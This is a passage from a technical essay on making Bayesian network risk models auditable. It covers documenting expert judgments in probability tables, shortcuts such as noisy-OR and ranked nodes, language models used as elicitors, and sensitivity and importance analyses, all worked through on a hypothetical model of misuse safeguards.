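| mild | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| severe | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The 0.29 came from a study of an urban line with a 30 mph speed limit. Bearfield and Marsh then applied the network to a hypothetical inter-city line with high-speed trains, using the same column of the table. In the network, a train that derails on straight track at 20 mph has the same probability of staying clear as one that derails at 100 mph. Bearfield and Marsh found the less severe accidents more likely on the inter-city line, mainly because its track was straight. They warned that the two speed ranges needed to be reviewed before anyone drew real conclusions.

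A prior probability is the probability of a state before the analyst enters any evidence about the case at hand. The 0.10 for N is a prior that depends on what attackers are doing. If new techniques made up a fifth of attempts, P(B) would rise to 0.0775 even if the safeguards stayed the same. Priors also affect conclusions about causes. In an example from Næss and Hanea, a drilling engineer has a 0.20 prior probability of poor competence. After he fails to respond properly to a surge of fluid into the well, this rises to 0.557. That figure depends on the 0.20 and on someone's division of engineers into "good" and "poor", so it is less precise than its three decimal places make it look.

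Omitted variables are the hardest to find because they appear in neither the diagram nor the tables. The review of health research recommends drawing relevant variables even when nobody can measure them, so that readers can see the gap in the data. Bearfield and Marsh acknowledge that their risk estimate could be wrong because of an omission. Their network begins once a train has derailed, but some conditions of the track and the service also affect whether it derails. A tight curve, for instance, might make a derailment both more likely and more serious, and the network doesn't capture that connection.

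### What the tables contain

A fault tree has different symbols for AND and OR gates. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) explains that a network encodes the gate in a table. A reader who sees only the diagram therefore cannot tell which gate the analyst meant. If the analyst had mistakenly filled in the table for B as an OR gate, the arrows would be the same, but the probability of T would be 0.26 instead of 0.047. Portinale and Bobbio address this by printing the logical function beside each variable that stands for a gate.

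A table can even contain a cause that the diagram doesn't show. In *Fault Trees and Belief Networks in Risk Modelling*, Uzhga-Rebrov and Kuleshova (2017) consider a part that fails if two others fail or if something outside the model damages it. They start from the table for an AND gate and replace its three zeros with q, the probability of outside damage. A fault tree can represent this too, although they say that in principle it cannot. The analyst adds an OR gate and a basic event, "outside damage", with probability q, which gives the same four entries. The tree is the better record here because the outside cause appears in it by name.

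Other entries come from calculations done outside the network. For a model of carbon dioxide pipelines, DNV's analysts ran separate software on a wide range of leaks and conditions, then imported the results into the network as what Næss and Hanea call "huge correlation tables". To check those numbers, a reviewer also has to check that software.

Size soon becomes the main obstacle. Take a variable with three states and five parents, each of which also has three states. The parents have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states. For each combination the analyst needs three probabilities that add up to 1, so she chooses two and the third follows:

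243 × 2 = 486 free numbers

A sixth parent of the same kind would raise this to 1,458. Næss and Hanea call it good practice to limit the number of parents and states, and warn that customers and other analysts may otherwise lose track of the reasoning behind the numbers.

The derailment table has only six numbers, so anyone can check it by eye. The probability of staying clear falls as the curve tightens and is higher at low speed, as expected. In the table with 243 rows, a reviewer confirming that one parent always has the expected effect would have to compare three rows for each of the 81 combinations of the other four parents. Checking all five parents would take 405 comparisons. Software can make these comparisons and confirm that each row adds up to 1, but someone who knows the system has to decide whether a row that breaks the pattern is a typing error or a real interaction between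 causes.

She can't compare most rows with experience either. A thousand recorded incidents, spread evenly, would provide about four per row, and real incidents cluster in the common combinations. An error in a rare row hardly affects the overall probability, so it may go unnoticed until someone uses the network for that situation. Analysts have shortcuts for filling large tables from a few judgments, but these add their own assumptions.

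Mistakes can go unnoticed in small models too. Uzhga-Rebrov and Kuleshova convert a fault tree with four basic events into a network. One variable in the network has three parents with two states each, so its table should have eight rows, but the printed table has nine because one combination appears twice. This is harmless because both rows have the same value. The fault tree contains a more serious error. They multiply the probabilities of two branches, 0.05 and 0.04, although the same basic event appears in both, and get 0.02 for the top event. Their network, which includes that event only once, gives about 0.05. A reader can catch the fault tree error by noticing the repeated event in the diagram, but has to read the table line by line to find the repeated row.

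### Comparisons in hydrogen safety and on the railways

Two studies directly compare a network with a conventional model of the same system. *Risk Modelling of a Hydrogen Refuelling Station Using a Bayesian Network*, from a 2009 hydrogen-safety conference, begins with the criticism that outsiders often find it hard to verify the probabilities in a conventional risk analysis. Its authors modelled a refuelling station as a network, using inputs from a detailed analysis of the station by DNV, and compared the network with that analysis, paying particular attention to transparency. They stress that the network has the advantage of showing explicitly which quantities depend on one another.

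That is an advantage over a tree with unstated independence, but the comparison is the modellers' own discussion of strengths and weaknesses, so it can't establish whether an outsider would find more errors in one model than in the other. One of the three modellers, Peter Friis Hansen, was a leading advocate of networks within DNV. Because the network started from the conventional analysis, it did not independently check that analysis's inputs.

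Pasman and Rogers (2019), in *QRA Including Utility for Decision Support of H2 Infrastructure Licensing*, also work on hydrogen. They call their network transparent because a user can display any intermediate result, but intermediate results are not assumptions. Their estimates depend on an assumed 80 per cent chance that a catastrophic leak of compressed hydrogen ignites immediately, and they admit that there is very little hard evidence from hydrogen incidents. They also give the population density as 4,000 people per square metre, but must have meant per square kilometre. A reader can spot both the weak evidence and the slip because Pasman and Rogers wrote their assumptions in prose.

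Bearfield and Marsh converted an existing event tree for train derailments into a Bayesian network and compared what each diagram showed. The tree followed a derailment through seven events, such as carriages falling over or the train hitting a structure, to twelve kinds of accident. It showed more clearly which combinations of events lead to which accident. In the network that logic was inside a probability table, and splitting the table into a hierarchy of smaller ones did not make it as clear as the tree. The network showed more clearly where the probability of one event depends on an earlier one. Bearfield and Marsh had seen inexperienced users of event trees who did not realise that the probabilities on the branches were conditional. They therefore recommend using both diagrams together.

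Their conversion also shows how a reviewer can misread a missing arrow. Only one arrow runs between any of the seven events, from "carriages fall" to "train hits a structure". A second train can hit the derailed train only if the first derailed towards the adjacent line, but no arrow connects those two events. The event tree stops branching where a later event is impossible or makes no difference to the outcome, and the conversion adds no arrow there. This does not affect the accident probabilities, but someone who used the same network to reason backwards from an accident to its causes could get a wrong answer. Bearfield and Marsh say that such uses may need more arrows.

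DNV's staff said something similar about bow-tie diagrams, which show an accident's causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Redrawing a bow-tie as a network makes the direct path from a threat to its consequences harder to see, but the bow-tie leaves out common causes because it treats the safety barriers as independent. Næss and Hanea collected these views from 12 people with experience of networks and from a workshop of four, three of whom belonged to the project team. The survey therefore represents informed users, not the outsiders who would have to review the models.

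The derailment study has similar limits, since it concerns one accident model and Bearfield and Marsh judged the clarity of the diagrams themselves. They had help from the engineer who drew the original event tree. After a short explanation of networks, he could identify the conditions that influence a derailment, and the exercise led him to re-examine some of his earlier probabilities. Some questions remained open, such as whether a train's weight affects its chance of falling over. The larger network also needed many more numbers than the tree. Of the six probabilities in the table for staying clear, one came from the original study and the engineer supplied the other five from his own judgment.

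## Documenting expert judgments in conditional probability tables

Five of the six numbers in the derailment table came from one engineer's judgment, and relying on expert judgment is common. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) cites a review of environmental risk networks in which 18 of 69 models relied on expert judgment alone and another 41 combined it with data. A reviewer can't recalculate a judgment but can check what question the experts answered, what evidence they had, how far they disagreed and how the analyst turned their answers into one number, if someone recorded all of these details.

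### From the question to the number

The entry 0.65 in the misuse network is the probability that account monitoring misses an attempt that uses a new technique. The analyst first has to define both variables so that two people reading the same log would classify an attempt the same way. "New" might mean that the technique was missing from the operator's catalogue on the day of the attempt, and "misses" might mean that monitoring raised no alert within 24 hours. Without the time limit, one expert might count an alert a week later as a miss and another might not, and their different definitions would look like a disagreement about the monitoring. The analyst also has to tell the experts which attempts count. The table covers every attempt with a new technique, including those the filter blocks, but an expert may well think only of those that get past the filter.

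A medical network illustrates the remaining steps. Graziadio and Wilson (2020), in *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations*, modelled a urine test for recognising flare-ups of chronic lung disease at home. Data were scarce, so they filled the tables using the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a procedure for expert workshops. Fourteen health professionals helped map how patients receive care. Two of them later supplied probabilities, although SHELF groups usually have four to eight experts. Everyone worked from a dossier of published studies, national statistics and the company's own test data.

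For each probability, the experts gave a low and a high value before their best estimate, so that the best estimate would not act as an anchor. If they disagreed, they had to settle on what a rational, impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion would believe. They agreed on 0.90 for the probability that a patient with the test recognises a flare-up, with a range from 0.80 to 0.97.

Graziadio and Wilson also report that the two experts did not feel able to estimate how often hospital doctors admit patients, so two hospital consultants supplied those numbers. Earlier, a minority of the professionals had said that decisions also depend on how well the patient is coping, but the modellers left that variable out because most did not agree. A reviewer can dispute the omission because the modellers reported it. But they printed only the agreed values, so she can't tell how much the experts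 disagreed at first. She can, however, find a mistake in the printed ranges. The probability of a flare-up runs from 0.40 to 0.55, so the probability of no flare-up should run from 0.45 to 0.60, but the table has 0.50 to 0.60.

The form of the questions matters more when there are hundreds of them. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* describes trying a numerical scale and imaginary lotteries with specialists in diseases of the oesophagus, but neither worked well. The modellers then wrote out each conditional probability as a fragment of text, next to a scale marked with both words and numbers. The completed sheets also help reviewers because they keep each answer beside its question.

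### What the protocols leave for a reviewer

| Protocol | How the answers become one number | What the file should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous rounds with feedback, then averaging if differences remain | Each expert's answer in each round |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Private estimates, a discussion, private revisions, then averaging | Both sets of estimates and the reasons for changes |
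| SHELF | Individual judgments, then agreement on an impartial observer's view | The individual judgments, the agreed distribution and notes of the discussion |
| Cooke's method | An average weighted by performance on questions with known answers | Those questions, the experts' answers, scores and weights |
| SSHAC | A team weighs competing models and builds a distribution | Workshop records, reviewers' comments and the team's replies |

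A reviewer can easily audit an average of expert judgments by recalculating it, changing the weights or leaving out an expert with a conflict of interest. She can't rerun the negotiation at the end of a SHELF workshop, so she depends on the notes.

In Cooke's method, the analyst also asks the experts calibration questions to which only she knows the answers. The experts usually give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each quantity. If an expert is well calibrated, about one of 20 true values should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th percentile and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th. An expert whose ranges miss eight of the 20 is overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight. A reviewer can recalculate the weights, but she has to assume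 that experts who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the real ones. That is doubtful for new misuse techniques, because the calibration questions would mostly concern familiar ones.

The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) designed its process in the 1990s, after two large American studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants produced very different results. Its chairman, Robert Budnitz, had served on the Lewis committee. In the more demanding versions of the process, specialists defend competing models at workshops, and a small team then builds a distribution that represents the range of technically defensible views. Participatory peer reviewers attend from early on and comment while the team can still revise its work, unlike the outside reviewers of WASH-1400. The SSHAC process produces the most complete record of the five, but it would be far too expensive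 to use for every entry in a large network.

The records modellers keep of expert judgments vary a good deal. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, collected tables from three networks that experts had filled in completely. For a network about bees, ten experts each gave two rounds of estimates with ranges, though the modellers had to reduce the number of states to finish in time. For one about polar bears, eight experts passed round a spreadsheet until they agreed, and each table has only one final version. A reviewer could leave out any one expert's estimates and recalculate the bee network, but not the polar bear network.

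Publications on expert elicitation also often don't report whether the experts were trained. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications on eliciting judgments for clinical trials, and only 22 reported training the experts. The share across all such publications is probably lower, because the review excluded those that described the procedure in too little detail.

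### Shortcuts for large tables

No protocol reduces the number of questions, which can run to hundreds for a single table. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* points out that a human expert "lacks a machine's uncompromising regularity". Analysts therefore ask for a few judgments and calculate the rest. (For the Dutch aviation model, experts gave rank correlations between variables instead of table entries.)

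**Noisy-OR.** Suppose five conditions can each make monitoring miss an attempt: a new technique, requests spread thinly over time, a stolen account, an unfamiliar language and a fault in the logs. The table for M then has 2⁵ = 32 rows. With noisy-OR the analyst needs six numbers, one for each cause and p₀ for all other causes together:

P(M misses) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

For each listed cause that is present, the product includes the probability that the cause does not produce a miss. Monitoring catches the attempt only if none of these causes produces a miss.

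In the misuse network, monitoring misses 0.15 of attempts with familiar techniques, so p₀ = 0.15. To reproduce the 0.65 for new techniques, p₁ has to be 0.588. If thinly spread requests have p₂ = 0.30, an attempt with both features has this probability of a miss:

1 − 0.85 × 0.412 × 0.70 = 0.755

The lecture slides *Canonical Models* list two versions of noisy-OR with a background term, and each requires a different question. The analyst can ask how likely a new technique is to cause a miss by itself (p₁ = 0.588), or how likely a miss is when a new technique is the only listed cause present (0.65). If she asks the second question but enters the answer as p₁, the table row for a new technique alone becomes 0.70 instead of 0.65. A reviewer can catch this error only if the file contains the exact wording of the question.

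She also has to assume that the causes act independently. This may not hold when a stolen account is combined with slow requests, because the account has a normal history and the requests produce no bursts, leaving monitoring with almost nothing to detect. To test the assumption, she asks the experts about a few combinations directly, or measures them, and compares the results with the formula. The modeller in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* had all eight probabilities for a variable with three causes, and noisy-OR gave nearly the same table. An extended version for variables with more than two states reduced another table from 54 numbers to 10. But Blomaard and colleagues cite a study in which such a version fitted at most half of the tables well in two of three networks. *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* also reports little evidence of how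 the shortcut affects a whole network's performance.

The **ranked nodes** method applies to variables with ordered states, such as low, medium and high. Each state occupies an equal part of a scale from 0 to 1. A formula combines the parents' positions on the scale, and the analyst spreads probability around the result with a bell-shaped curve cut off at 0 and 1. Laitila and Virtanen (2022), in *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks*, call this formula the weight expression. The choice of expression can matter more than the weights. Suppose one parent is high (0.83), the other is low (0.17), and both have a weight of 5. The weighted mean is 0.50 (medium), the weighted minimum is 0.28 (low), and the weighted maximum is 0.72 (high).

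The reviewer has to accept that the states are evenly spaced, that each parent's effect is always in the same direction and that one expression applies to the whole table. Rows in which the parents have opposing effects are the best test, because the expressions differ most there.

**Interpolation.** The experts describe only anchor rows, for example the rows where all parents are in their best or their worst state. In a method called InterBeta, the analyst fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters α and β, to each of the two rows. Every other row gets a weight W between 0 and 1:

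α = W × α(best) + (1 − W) × α(worst)

She calculates β in the same way. This assumes that the child's probabilities follow a beta curve and change smoothly from worst to best. If W comes from separate weights for the parents, it also assumes that no combination of parents has an extra effect. These assumptions can be tested by asking the expert about an intermediate row that was not used in the fitting.

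### Results on known tables

Blomaard and colleagues tried to reconstruct 34 tables that experts had filled in. They measured the error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match, and counted the rows in which the most likely state was the same. These are some results for the largest table, from the polar bear network:

| Method | Numbers needed | Mean divergence | Same most likely state |
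|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| InterBeta, with a weight for each parent | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
| InterBeta, with a weight for each row | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |
| Functional interpolation, best version | 32 | 0.25 | 63% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |

The 11-number version needs 96 per cent fewer numbers than the full table, but it gets the most likely state wrong in nearly a quarter of the rows. More questions did not always help, since adding a middle row to the 8-number version raised the divergence from 0.23 to 1.03.

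These results are best cases, because the researchers chose the settings that most closely fitted the known table, which an analyst who needs a shortcut would not have. The 34 tables are also not all distinct, since eleven are versions of one eight-row table from the bee network. Functional interpolation requires an answer for every combination of the parents' extreme states. In those eleven tables, these combinations make up all eight rows, so its perfect scores on them were automatic.

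Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, compared two shortcuts for filling in the tables, ranked nodes and the weighted sum method, at a working software laboratory in Brazil. In the weighted sum method, experts describe combinations of parent states that naturally go together, and the analyst combines those descriptions, weighting them by each parent's influence. The researchers built two networks, one for choosing software features and one for choosing screen designs, and filled in each network's tables by both methods, keeping the arrows and priors the same.

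The experts had said which outcome they expected in each of 15 scenarios. The weighted sum method matched 13 of these expectations and ranked nodes matched 8. This measures how faithfully each method reproduced the experts' views, since the expectations did not come from observed outcomes. Both methods ranked the team's chosen designs highest, but their probabilities sometimes differed widely. For one rejected design, the weighted sum network gave a 70 per cent probability of high value, while the ranked nodes network gave 5 per cent and put the other 95 per cent on medium. A reviewer who saw only the rankings would miss this difference. For each ranked-nodes table, the paper prints the expression, weights and spread that a reviewer needs to regenerate it, along with the remaining error.

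### Simplifying the structure first

An analyst can also reduce the table before asking anyone to fill it. Drury and colleagues tested five ways of doing this on a table with 24 rows, from a heart-disease network based on more than 200,000 health records. The child variable was anxiety, and its parents were depression, high blood pressure, sex and sleep duration. They added up the errors in the probability of anxiety over all 24 rows:

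- Removing the least informative parent left 12 numbers to estimate and a total error of 0.65.
- Merging two parents into one intermediate variable with an AND gate left 8 numbers and an error of 0.51.
- Combining all the parents by a fixed rule left 2 numbers and an error of 1.27.
- Giving each parent its own independent mechanism, as in noisy-OR, left 9 numbers and an error of 0.55.
- Letting some parents share a mechanism left 14 numbers and an error of 0.37.

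The last result is an average error of about 0.015 per row. Anxiety was often rare, so even a small error can be a large share of its probability. The paper's text ranks independent mechanisms above merging, but merging scored better. These results, too, are best cases, because a computer searched for the simplification closest to the known table.

Merging has an advantage over a shortcut inside the table because a reviewer can see the intermediate variable in the diagram and question it. A removed parent does not appear anywhere unless the analyst records the removal and the reason.

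### Language models as experts

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) asked language models to fill in the tables of 80 published networks, given the arrows and a description of each variable. Most models did better than a uniform guess, which gives every state the same probability. Asking about each state separately usually worked better than asking for the whole distribution at once. Estimates taken from the probability a model assigns to the next word, such as "true", did worse than random numbers.

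Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks whose probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1 and worst of the language models on those with more uncertainty, which the researchers interpreted as overconfidence. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. One of the networks on which the models failed concerned industrial dust explosions. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rankings are weak evidence about current ones.

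Nafar and colleagues scored the language models' answers against published tables, so a good score means the answers agree with other modellers' estimates, not necessarily with how often events actually occur. The networks were public, so the language models may have been trained on them. The researchers warn that beating a uniform guess does not qualify a model for safety-critical use.

They recommend using the answers as a starting point and updating them with data. The analyst treats the model's probability q as if it came from α earlier observations. If c of n real cases had the outcome, the updated probability is:

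p = (α × q + c) / (α + n)

With q = 0.65, α = 10 and 9 misses in 20 real attempts, p is 15.5 / 30, or about 0.52. Across the 80 networks, a GPT-4o starting point combined with as few as three data samples came closer to the published tables than 30 samples alone. An auditor can see how much each source contributed if the file includes α, the prompt, the model version and every answer. Perkusich and colleagues also mention having a language model extract statistics from publications and using a separate calculation to turn them into tables. This approach is easier to audit because a reviewer can look up each statistic.

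### A specimen record

This record documents the probability of 0.65 in the misuse network. The experts, evidence and answers are invented, like the rest of the example. The procedure is IDEA, with the experts weighted equally.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Entry | Probability that monitoring misses an attempt, given a new technique: 0.65 (range 0.50 to 0.80) |
| Question | "Of 100 attempts using a technique absent from our catalogue that day, including any the filter blocks, how many would monitoring fail to flag within 24 hours?" |
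| Date and system | 12 March 2026, monitoring version 4.1 |
| Evidence shown | 40 simulated attempts, of which monitoring missed 24; no confirmed real cases |
| Combining rule | Mean of the second-round estimates and of their lower and upper limits, fixed before the first round |
| Consistency check | 0.10 × 0.65 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.20, the overall miss rate in tests |
| Dissent | Expert E: the network should include the attacker's skill; unresolved |
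| Ask again if | The operator changes the monitoring or confirms ten real cases |

| Expert | First estimate | Final estimate (range) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, designed the monitoring | 0.35 | 0.50 (0.35–0.65) | Account behaviour changes less than wording; moved up after discussing the simulated misses |
| B, runs the monitoring | 0.60 | 0.60 (0.45–0.75) | Stayed with the simulation result |
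| C, bank fraud analyst | 0.70 | 0.65 (0.50–0.80) | New kinds of fraud often go unnoticed at first |
| D, security tester | 0.75 | 0.70 (0.55–0.85) | Real attackers are more patient than simulated ones |
| E, outside researcher | 0.90 | 0.80 (0.65–0.95) | People who invent techniques also know how to keep an account inconspicuous |

A reviewer can confirm that the final estimates average 0.65, and that the average rises to 0.69 without expert A, who designed the system under assessment. She can also see that the combined range, 0.50 to 0.80, is much narrower than the 0.35 to 0.95 that the experts' own ranges cover, because averaging the limits hides part of the disagreement.

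E's dissent needs a different response because no value in this cell can represent it. E thinks that, even among attempts with new techniques, skilled attackers tend to evade both safeguards. To include this in the network, the analyst would have to add a variable for skill, with arrows to both safeguards, and ask the experts to fill in two larger tables. Replacing 0.65 with 0.80 instead would raise the probability of a successful attempt from 0.047 to 0.055, but it would also raise monitoring's overall miss rate to 0.215, above the 0.20 found in tests.

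## Reporting sensitivity and the value of further evidence

If the rate at which monitoring misses new techniques rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the range in the specimen record, the probability of a successful attempt rises from 0.039 to 0.055. A reviewer needs this kind of calculation for every doubtful number.

### Changing one entry

In a one-way sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one table entry, keeps the others and recalculates. Let p be the probability that an attempt uses a new technique (N), which has been 0.10 so far. The probability that both safeguards miss the attempt is:

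P(B) = p × 0.55 × 0.65 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 + 0.35p

In an ordinary Bayesian network, the probability of an event plotted against any single table entry is a straight line. The probability is a sum of products, one for each complete combination of states in which the event occurs. Each product contains one entry from each table, so no entry appears in it twice. *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond* (Leonelli, Görgen and Smith, 2015) describes an exception. If a network reuses the same table at successive points in time, an entry can appear several times in one product, and the line becomes a curve.

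The reviewer can easily check the model's results using the straight line. She runs the model with p = 0 and p = 1, gets 0.0075 and 0.3575, and draws a line between them. If the model's result at p = 0.10 isn't on that line, something else changed between the runs.

Once someone enters evidence, the result is a ratio of two straight lines. If the operator learns that both safeguards missed an attempt, the probability that it used a new technique is:

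P(N given B) = P(N and B) / P(B) = 0.3575p / (0.0075 + 0.35p)

This gives 0.33 when p is 0.01, 0.84 when p is 0.10 and 0.92 when p is 0.20. An error in p therefore matters much more when p is small. *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025) gives the general formula that GeNIe, a widely used network program, calculates. If the result is (ap + b) / (cp + d), its slope is (ad − bc) / (cp + d)². In the example, the slope is about 22 at p = 0.01 and 1.5 at p = 0.10. A slope means little unless the analyst also reports the evidence and the starting value. In an extreme case from *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011), an infinitesimal change in one entry moves a result by 0.5.

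Each row of a probability table must add up to 1, so an analyst who raises one entry has to lower others. If the row has more than two entries, she must choose how to divide the reduction among them. Suppose monitoring could respond to a new technique with no alert (0.65), a late alert (0.20) or a prompt alert (0.15), and she raises the first to 0.80. Proportional covariation keeps the ratio between the other two, which become 0.114 and 0.086. Uniform covariation would make both 0.10. *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2019) gives an example in which an entry had to move to about 0.6 under either scheme to bring a result within a required limit. Under a third scheme, which keeps the entries in the same order of size, no value of that entry was enough. Proportional covariation is the usual choice, but the analyst should still name the scheme she used.

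### Changing several entries

Within one table, the effects of several changes add up, because only one row applies to any attempt. Changes in different tables can have a combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose p is actually 0.20, the filter misses 0.70 of new techniques instead of 0.55, and monitoring misses 0.80 instead of 0.65. These changes raise P(B) by 0.035, 0.010 and 0.008 when made separately, a total of 0.053, but by 0.0755 when made together, from 0.0425 to 0.118. Together they also raise the filter's overall miss rate from 0.10 to 0.18, which may be inconsistent with the operator's test results. An analyst who varies several entries has to check that the combination still fits the data.

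Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, start from a required result and look for changes that would produce it. In one example, there is smoke in a building and people are leaving, and the network gives a 2.87 per cent probability that someone tampered with the fire alarm. Reducing this to 1 per cent by changing only one entry in the network's probability tables requires lowering the prior probability of tampering from 2 to 0.7 per cent. Changing the entries in the alarm's own table together also works, but changing any one of them alone does not, so a reader of a one-way analysis might wrongly conclude that this table doesn't matter.

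When many changes would work, Chan and Darwiche prefer the one that disturbs the network's probabilities least. Their measure, the Chan-Darwiche distance, compares the new and old probabilities of every complete combination of states. It is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio of new to old, minus the logarithm of the smallest. For one entry of a two-state variable, this is the change in the logarithm of the odds. Raising monitoring's miss rate from 0.65 to 0.80 raises the odds from 1.86 to 4:

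D = ln(4 / 1.86) ≈ 0.77

The odds of any result from the network, with or without evidence, can then change by a factor of at most e^0.77, or about 2.15, so P(T) must lie between 0.023 and 0.097. The actual figure is 0.055, so the bound is loose, but it also applies to future queries.

*Finding an ε-close Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2023) notes that the distance becomes infinite when an entry moves away from 0, so the analyst has to test zero entries directly. The table for B has three zeros, based partly on the assumption that an attempt caught by the filter never gets through. If the filter's block failed in 1 per cent of the cases that monitoring missed, P(B) would rise by only 0.0016, even though the distance would be infinite.

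### How uncertain each entry is

A slope does not depend on how uncertain the entry is. In a global, or variance-based, analysis, the analyst gives each uncertain entry a probability distribution and calculates its share of the variance in the result. An entry's first-order Sobol index is the share it causes alone, and its total index adds the share it causes in combination with other entries. Suppose p has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and monitoring's miss rate on new techniques has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.08. With everything else fixed, p alone accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in P(B), the miss rate alone for 9 per cent and their interaction for 1 per cent.

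*Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) compared the two approaches on a network built from 30,985 responses to a European survey about the pandemic, treating 55 of the network's 588 entries as uncertain. The rank correlation between the slopes and the total indices was only 0.46, and the entry with the second-steepest slope had almost no effect on the variance. The calculation took from under a second to 13 seconds across eight networks, so computing time is not a good reason to omit it.

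The individual rankings are less convincing. The most influential entry in the paper's text differs from the one in its table. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli also gave every entry the same variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.14, even where the entry itself was 0.026. They note that experts could supply the distributions instead. An analyst with records like the specimen could use the ranges in those records. Their method treats the entries as independent, although a test result such as the filter's overall miss rate constrains several of them jointly.

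Analysts also calculate Sobol indices for whole variables, which measure how much the target depends on each variable's state. To find weak numbers in the tables, an auditor needs the indices for individual entries. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a network study of public opinion, combines variable indices with tests of individual table entries.

### Adding and removing arrows

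None of these methods changes the network's arrows. To test an arrow, the analyst builds a second network and compares the results. Removing the arrow from N to the monitoring result (M) returns P(T) to the original tree's value of 0.0249, so this arrow accounts for nearly half of the estimated probability of success.

Adding an arrow is harder because it needs new numbers. An arrow from the filter's result (C) to M could represent expert E's objection about skilled attackers, but M's table would then have four rows, and nobody has estimated them. The existing miss rates still set bounds on P(B). It is 0.02 if the two kinds of miss overlap as little as those rates allow, and 0.10 if monitoring misses everything that the filter misses. P(T) is therefore between 0.025 and 0.105. This range shows how much P(T) depends on E's objection, and the analyst can report it without another expert workshop.

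### What published reports leave out

In *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues tested how imprecise probabilities affected diagnosis in real medical networks. Such experiments led some researchers to suggest that networks tolerate inaccurate probabilities, but *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) judged the results inconclusive.

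Most modellers now report some kind of sensitivity analysis. In *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2025) tested a reporting checklist on 15 papers. Of the 14 to which the question applied, 11 described a sensitivity analysis and eight described validation or verification. The sample is small, and five of the papers had also informed the checklist. The count doesn't distinguish between one-way, multi-way, global and structural analyses.

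Two reviews from 2026 do make such distinctions, though for health models of other kinds:

- *A systematic review of mathematical models for soil-transmitted helminthiasis control strategies* covered 42 studies of intestinal worms. Twenty-two included a sensitivity analysis, of which 19 were local (small changes around the chosen values), four global and five structural, with some overlap.
- *Decision-analytic models in the economic evaluation of community health worker programmes globally* found some sensitivity analysis in 97 per cent of studies. It was one-way in 57 per cent and multi-way in 14 per cent, while 51 per cent varied their inputs according to probability distributions.

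If network modellers behave similarly, the tests most often missing from reports are those that vary several entries together and those that vary the structure. *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks* (Rohmer, 2020) found that most of the methods researchers had studied also vary one entry at a time, according to Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli. Readers can seldom run the missing tests themselves. *Reusability of Bayesian Networks case studies* surveyed 147 papers and found that only 18 per cent gave enough information for someone else to reuse the network.

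### Comparison with fault-tree importance measures

A regulator used to fault trees will expect Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth. Some analysts also report Birnbaum importance, which is the probability of the top event when a basic event is certain, minus the probability of the top event when that basic event is impossible. For a network variable without parents, this is the slope of the straight line relating the top event's probability to the variable's probability, so a program that calculates slopes already provides it. In the misuse network, it is 0.96 for the unprotected endpoint (E).

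For a variable with parents, "certain" can mean two things. If the filter breaks and misses everything, P(T) rises to 0.204. If the operator learns that the filter missed a particular attempt, a miss by monitoring also becomes more likely, and P(T) rises to 0.428. The risk achievement worth of C is 4.3 in the first sense and 9.0 in the second. In the original tree, both calculations gave 0.204 because the events were independent. A regulator who wants to know how much depends on the filter needs the 4.3, and the analyst has to say which figure she reports.

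| Measure | What it tells a regulator | How to obtain it from a network |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely importance | How much of the present risk involves this failure | Recalculate with the failure impossible |
| Risk achievement worth | How much worse the risk would be if the safeguard failed completely | Recalculate with failure certain in every row |
| Birnbaum importance | How far the result moves as the probability changes | The slope, for a variable without parents |
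| Total Sobol index | Which doubtful number causes most of the doubt in the result | Calculate it for the table entries |

The rankings that the familiar measures produce can depend on how far each probability is allowed to vary, so they are hard to interpret without those ranges. Moving to a network does not solve this problem. Shortle (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Integrated Safety Assessment Model (ISAM)*, ranked events in the US Federal Aviation Administration's risk model. In one set of take-off accidents, the aircraft's failure to lift off ranked first when every probability could vary from 0 to 1, but fifth when most of the ranges were narrower. Shortle also warned that the results of every method might change with the baseline probabilities.

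### What further evidence is worth

An entry can have a large effect on the result without affecting what anyone should do. Suppose each attempt that gets past both safeguards costs 100 units, and an extra safeguard costs 3 units per attempt and cuts P(B) by 90 per cent. The expected costs per attempt are:

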